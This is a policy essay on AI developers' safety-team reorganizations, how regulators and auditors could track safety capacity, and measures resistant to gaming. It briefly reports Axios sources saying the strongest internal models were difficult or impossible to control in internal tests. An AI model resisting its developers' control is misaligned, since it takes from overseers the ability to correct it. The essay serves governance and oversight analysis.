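Assessing a reorganization before it happens can change the plan. The company might keep two evaluators for another month, record how they interpreted borderline results, or name a successor. These steps become difficult once the team is gone. OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before it changes its governance, which is a precedent for advance notice, but the duty covers only one company and doesn't require a safety assessment.

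### Arguments over a stronger duty

A stronger law could require developers to check, before a reorganization, whether it affects anything their safety arguments rely on. Developers would record each check and notify a regulator of the most serious changes. Operators of large British chemical sites already have a similar duty to revise their safety reports.

Companies would object to the staff time required. Suppose a developer makes 200 organizational changes a year, of which 180 need a half-hour check, 15 need two days of work and five need 30 days. The total is about 190 working days, less than a year's work for one full-time employee. It could be several times higher in the first year, because the company would first have to work out which roles its safety arguments rely on. Proponents can answer that not knowing this is already a problem.

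Even modest requirements meet resistance. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators dropped an independent audit requirement from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

The more serious worry is that the duty would prevent useful reorganizations. A slow review would have delayed whatever OpenAI gained by bringing its safety staff closer to research. For a company that releases a model every two months, a wait of 20 working days would take up nearly half the cycle. Safety teams also have to change quickly when a new danger appears.

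One option is to let the developer merge its teams at once but bar it from releasing another frontier model until it has checked that someone competent still does each necessary job. The EU code applies similar logic to models, requiring a company to assess a deliberate change to a model before offering the changed version. Delaying the release would work well for evaluators, whose next deadline is the next release, but not for the people who monitor models already in service, because a gap in monitoring matters from the first day. The company would need to have replacements for those people ready before anyone moved.

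Confidentiality is easier to deal with. A company may have good reasons not to announce a merger, a dismissal or a security team's weaknesses, and employees have a right to some privacy, but the company can tell a regulator without telling the public. Regulators already receive more sensitive material. Signatories of the EU code give the AI Office their frameworks without redactions, and California exempts reports on internal use from its public records law. An assessment can also refer to roles instead of names. The public learns little under this arrangement, so oversight depends on whether the regulator reads what it receives.

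Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge a reorganization. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Evaluating a model takes different skills from judging whether a department can cope with fewer people. If an inexperienced regulator approved a bad merger, the company would have that approval as an excuse when something went wrong.

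In nuclear regulation, the company analyzes the change and the regulator checks the analysis. If ten developers each reported five major changes a year, and each review took two people two weeks, the reviews would take 200 person-weeks. That would occupy four or five people, or about an eighth of the EU unit. The regulator could manage this if it sampled records and asked questions, but probably not if every change needed its approval. It should also expect some of the paperwork to be poor, as ONR found at Hartlepool even after two decades of practice.

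A stronger reporting duty could also lead companies to write less down. If naming a team in a framework means having to report its closure, lawyers will advise against naming it. The nuclear industry avoids this problem because every licensee must have a justified baseline for its organization, so a licensee cannot avoid the duty by leaving its structure vague. An AI law would need a similar minimum requirement, and Measures 8.1 and 8.2 of the EU code come close to providing one.

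Published proposals have come close to stating a duty that applies when a developer reorganizes. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case asked for evidence about the organization but did not list reorganizations as a trigger. A company that adopted METR's draft framework could add a rule about reorganizations to the framework's sections on responsibilities and resources.

Regulators could begin to address reorganizations without new legislation. The AI Office could ask every signatory to include the loss of key safety functions among the conditions that would undermine a model report. New York's new office could go further, because section 1429 allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could require developers to report any closure or merger of a team their framework relies on, and the date they assessed its effect. The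 office could then prioritize questioning developers that made the assessment only after the change.

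## Tracking a developer's safety capacity from outside

Outsiders learn of most changes to AI developers' safety teams from leaks and resignations, and the information companies volunteer goes out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, came out in July and included OpenAI's answers to an April survey. OpenAI's answers identified Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems and listed Preparedness among its teams. By the end of July, Heidecke's departure was public and the head of Preparedness had left the role.

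To judge whether a developer can still support its safety arguments, an outsider would need to track about seven things.

| Measure | What it would show | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Filled safety roles | Whether someone is doing each job the safety case relies on | Some leaders' names |
| Single-expert posts | Where one resignation would end a skill | Almost nothing |
| Turnover | How fast experience is leaving | Resignations that make the news, mostly of senior people |
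| Computing power for safety | Whether staff can run the tests and experiments they need | Anthropic's figures for one week |
| Time for testing | How thorough the tests could have been | A few survey answers and complaints |
| Overdue actions | Whether the company fixes problems it knows about | Almost nothing |
| Authority to delay | Whether a warning can move a launch date | Formal powers and a few delayed releases |

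A company probably has most of this information in its staffing, computing and project records. But it may not know which posts depend on a single expert unless it keeps something like a nuclear baseline.

### Grades from public evidence

For the index, the institute collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weigh as they saw fit. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

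The index is most useful on promises and formal authority. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. They also criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The survey adds a little on testing. Two companies reported that the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, and OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using a model widely before outside tests of it had finished.

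None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators measures staff numbers, vacancies or departures. The institute did ask companies in a survey how many full-time technical staff worked on each safety team, with each person counted once. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and that its method may undervalue safety culture.

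Other headcounts come from single sources, such as a former employee's estimate of OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024 and a campaign group's figure for Google's AI responsibility team. These figures cover different kinds of work, so they can't be meaningfully compared. An outsider could instead count the people named on a company's safety papers. That count would miss staff who monitor models and never publish, and it would include people who had left the company but whose last papers were still coming out.

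The institute's report lists two other ratings. The nonprofit SaferAI grades companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. A company that closed a team without editing its framework would presumably keep its grade. AI Lab Watch, a site by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, more broadly assesses companies' efforts to prevent catastrophes, but its last update was in September 2025, before the year's reorganizations at OpenAI and Google.

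### Auditing the company instead of the model

Someone with access to a company's records could learn much more. Miles Brundage, who had led AGI Readiness at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote independent audits (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). Its founding proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), argues that auditors should examine the whole company. An accurate audit of one product can still mislead if, for example, it leaves out an internal model with wider permissions.

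The proposal has four levels of assurance. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access to the organization | Cost | What could escape the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Organization chart, list of key staff, interviews about reporting lines | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months at least | Records of decisions and computing power; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
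| 3 | Several years | Any process or decision, as it happens | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues thought Level 1 was achievable immediately and expected Level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought Levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. A Level 1 auditor could check whether key safety roles were filled. A Level 2 auditor could probably check most of the seven measures, since decision records and interviews should show whether anyone had ever managed to delay a launch.

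The proposal is weak at tracking reorganizations because it has auditors review slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. If they had finished a review of OpenAI on June 30, 2026, and returned six months later, they would not have examined the July merger of safety and research, or anything that followed it, until the end of December.

The proposal partly addresses this with a certificate that would list its assumptions and lapse automatically if one stopped being true. In aviation, a company must already apply to amend its certificate if an organizational change means it no longer meets the requirements. But the triggers that Brundage and colleagues give are training runs, releases and incidents, not reorganizations, and they concede that there is no consensus on how large a change should count. An auditor could make reorganizations a trigger by listing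 the necessary safety roles among the certificate's assumptions.

It also matters who picks the auditor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reported in September that both companies were calling for outside checks while developing private oversight systems. Letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, so the proposal calls for new ways of paying auditors. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as closer to a think tank that will run some pilots, and it does not plan to do most of the auditing itself.

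Access for outside evaluators has improved somewhat. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This stops a developer from preparing its model for the test. It doesn't help an auditor assess safety capacity, which requires staff lists and decision records.

### Collecting weak signals

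ONR has a less resource-intensive way to notice decline between full inspections. *Using Cultural "Warning Flags" within the Office for Nuclear Regulation* (Sugden, 2024) explains the reasoning with the case of Davis-Besse, an American nuclear plant. In 2002, a football-sized hole was discovered in the lid of its reactor vessel. Leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only three-eighths of an inch of lining to hold it back. Nobody caught the problem earlier partly because the US regulator had failed to put together information it already had.

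ONR's inspectors therefore record small observations from routine visits, such as an untidy work area or a gap in someone's competence, that wouldn't justify a report on their own. They sort these under nine warning flags, which ONR drew from reviews of past accidents: complacency, compromised decisions, poor relations with the regulator, deviation from standards, isolation from the rest of the industry, poorly managed change, missed chances to learn, inconsistent leadership and disengaged staff. Each flag has a positive version, so inspectors also record what is going well.

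In a pilot, about 20 inspectors covering two licensed sites collected around 30 observations a month. After six months, five inspectors grouped the observations on wall charts and looked for patterns. The results helped ONR decide what to inspect and how closely to watch each site. Sugden, who works for ONR, reports that inspectors became more aware of culture and more confident about recording weak signals. No one yet knows whether the observations predict accidents.

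Several flags have fairly clear counterparts at AI developers. Signs of poorly managed change include putting a change in too low a category and making optimistic assumptions about its risks. An AI developer shows the same weakness if it closes a team before deciding who will take over its work. Rushing safety tests to meet a launch date would count as compromised decision-making. If a safeguard fails again after the company has strengthened it, as David Robinson says happened at OpenAI, that may be missed learning. Outside evaluators, like ONR's inspectors, can observe whether a company answers their questions promptly or argues over every finding.

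Isolation is harder to interpret. ONR treats security as a possible excuse for not sharing information, but AI developers often have good reasons to keep details from rivals and attackers.

The larger difficulty is that outsiders see a small and skewed sample of what happens at an AI developer. They hear a handful of stories, nearly all bad, because people rarely leak the news that a handover went well. ONR's pilot, by contrast, produced roughly 180 observations in six months, both good and bad, from people who were regularly on site. Comparing companies by their number of bad stories would largely measure how willing their employees are to talk to reporters. The evaluators Anthropic plans to embed could also collect ordinary observations, if their agreements allowed it.

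### Warning before or after the loss

Lagging indicators record failures that have already happened, such as security breaches, while leading indicators measure conditions that make future failures more likely, such as a growing backlog of repairs. Sugden warns that good scores and an absence of major accidents do not show that a company is managing its risks, and can make it complacent. An AI developer could lose half its testers the day after a release and still have no incidents for months, because the model in service had been tested properly.

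Leading indicators give earlier warning but also more false alarms. A backlog, for example, may never cause harm. The same event can be both a lagging and a leading indicator, as when a resignation reflects whatever drove the person out and also signals trouble with the next evaluation. Turnover is a late sign of lost safety capacity, because by the time it rises the experienced people have already left. Overtime and roles that only one person can fill can reveal the danger while those people are still there.

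### What employees tell reporters

Employees sometimes notice problems before they show up in any indicator. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report published on November 24, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several said executives did not grasp how severe the risks were.

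OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, since so many sources are unlikely to have invented it and neither company denied it in its reply. But we can infer little from it about how many employees share the fear. Mills does not give the sources' jobs or say how many worked at each company, so two dozen people could be most of a safety department or a tiny part of two large workforces. Some who described the debates were outsiders. Employees satisfied with their company's safety work have less reason to call a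 reporter, and others may stay silent because they fear losing their jobs or equity.

The sources also described models and executives, but not staffing, computing power or testing time. Everything they described could be true of a company whose safety team was growing.

The inspectors who audited British Energy could check what staff told them against company documents. A reporter usually can't do that, but can ask for details that someone else could check. Robinson's account of the training run that continued after an alarm is more useful than a general statement of worry, because OpenAI's records would show whether it is true. Anthropic's delay can be checked in the same way.

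### More staff, less capacity

Suppose a developer has 20 testers, who together can work 4,400 days a year. It releases five models a year, and each needs 800 days of testing. The testing takes 4,000 days, so the team has 10% more time than it needs.

A year later the company announces that it has expanded the team from 20 to 30 people. They can work 6,600 days, but training the ten recruits takes 400 days of the recruits' time and 200 days of their colleagues' time, which leaves 6,000. The company now releases eight models a year, and each needs 1,100 days of testing because the models can carry out longer tasks. The work has grown to 8,800 days, and the larger team can do only 68% of it.

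The company might solve this with automation. If AI tools halved the human work on each release, the total would fall to 4,400 days and the team would again have time to spare. But suppose the only tester qualified to judge the biology results then resigns, and all ten recruits are software engineers. The team still has 29 people and plenty of time, but nobody who can support the claim that the model is safe in biology. A useful measure would compare days available with days needed in each subject separately, and report the worst result instead of the average.

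### Measures that are hard to fake

The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades to put reputational pressure on companies, which also gives them a reason to improve the measure instead of the safety work. They could raise their safety headcount by relabeling product engineers as safety staff, or their safety computing by counting every filter that runs on a chatbot. They could reduce overdue actions by extending the deadlines, or loosening the wording, as British Energy's managers did with their enablers.

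A measure is harder to fake if someone outside the company keeps the records or if faking it would be expensive. Four measures meet this test reasonably well.

The first is the number of working days that outside testers had with the version the company released. The testers can keep their own count. It includes only days with the released version because a company may change the model after testing. Google DeepMind, for example, told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release.

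Another indicator is the number of launches that safety staff delayed, measured against dates the company set before it saw the test results. Without that condition, a company could announce an unrealistic date and take credit for missing it. Real delays cost money, so few companies would stage them. But a low count is ambiguous, because the tests may have found nothing wrong.

Outsiders can also track how many of their own recommendations remain open. The nuclear inspectors kept such a list for British Energy and decided when to close each item. If METR or a government institute did the same for an AI developer, the company could not shorten the list by marking its own work as complete.

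The last method is an exercise for posts that depend on one expert. An auditor picks a subject without warning and asks the second person listed for it to judge an old set of test results alone. A developer can easily list someone who lacks the skill, but that person will probably fail the exercise.

A company can still refuse to take part, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company denies access without a good reason. A company does have a good reason not to publish the names of irreplaceable specialists, since competitors could use the list to recruit them. It could give the names to an auditor and publish only the number of subjects that depend on one person.
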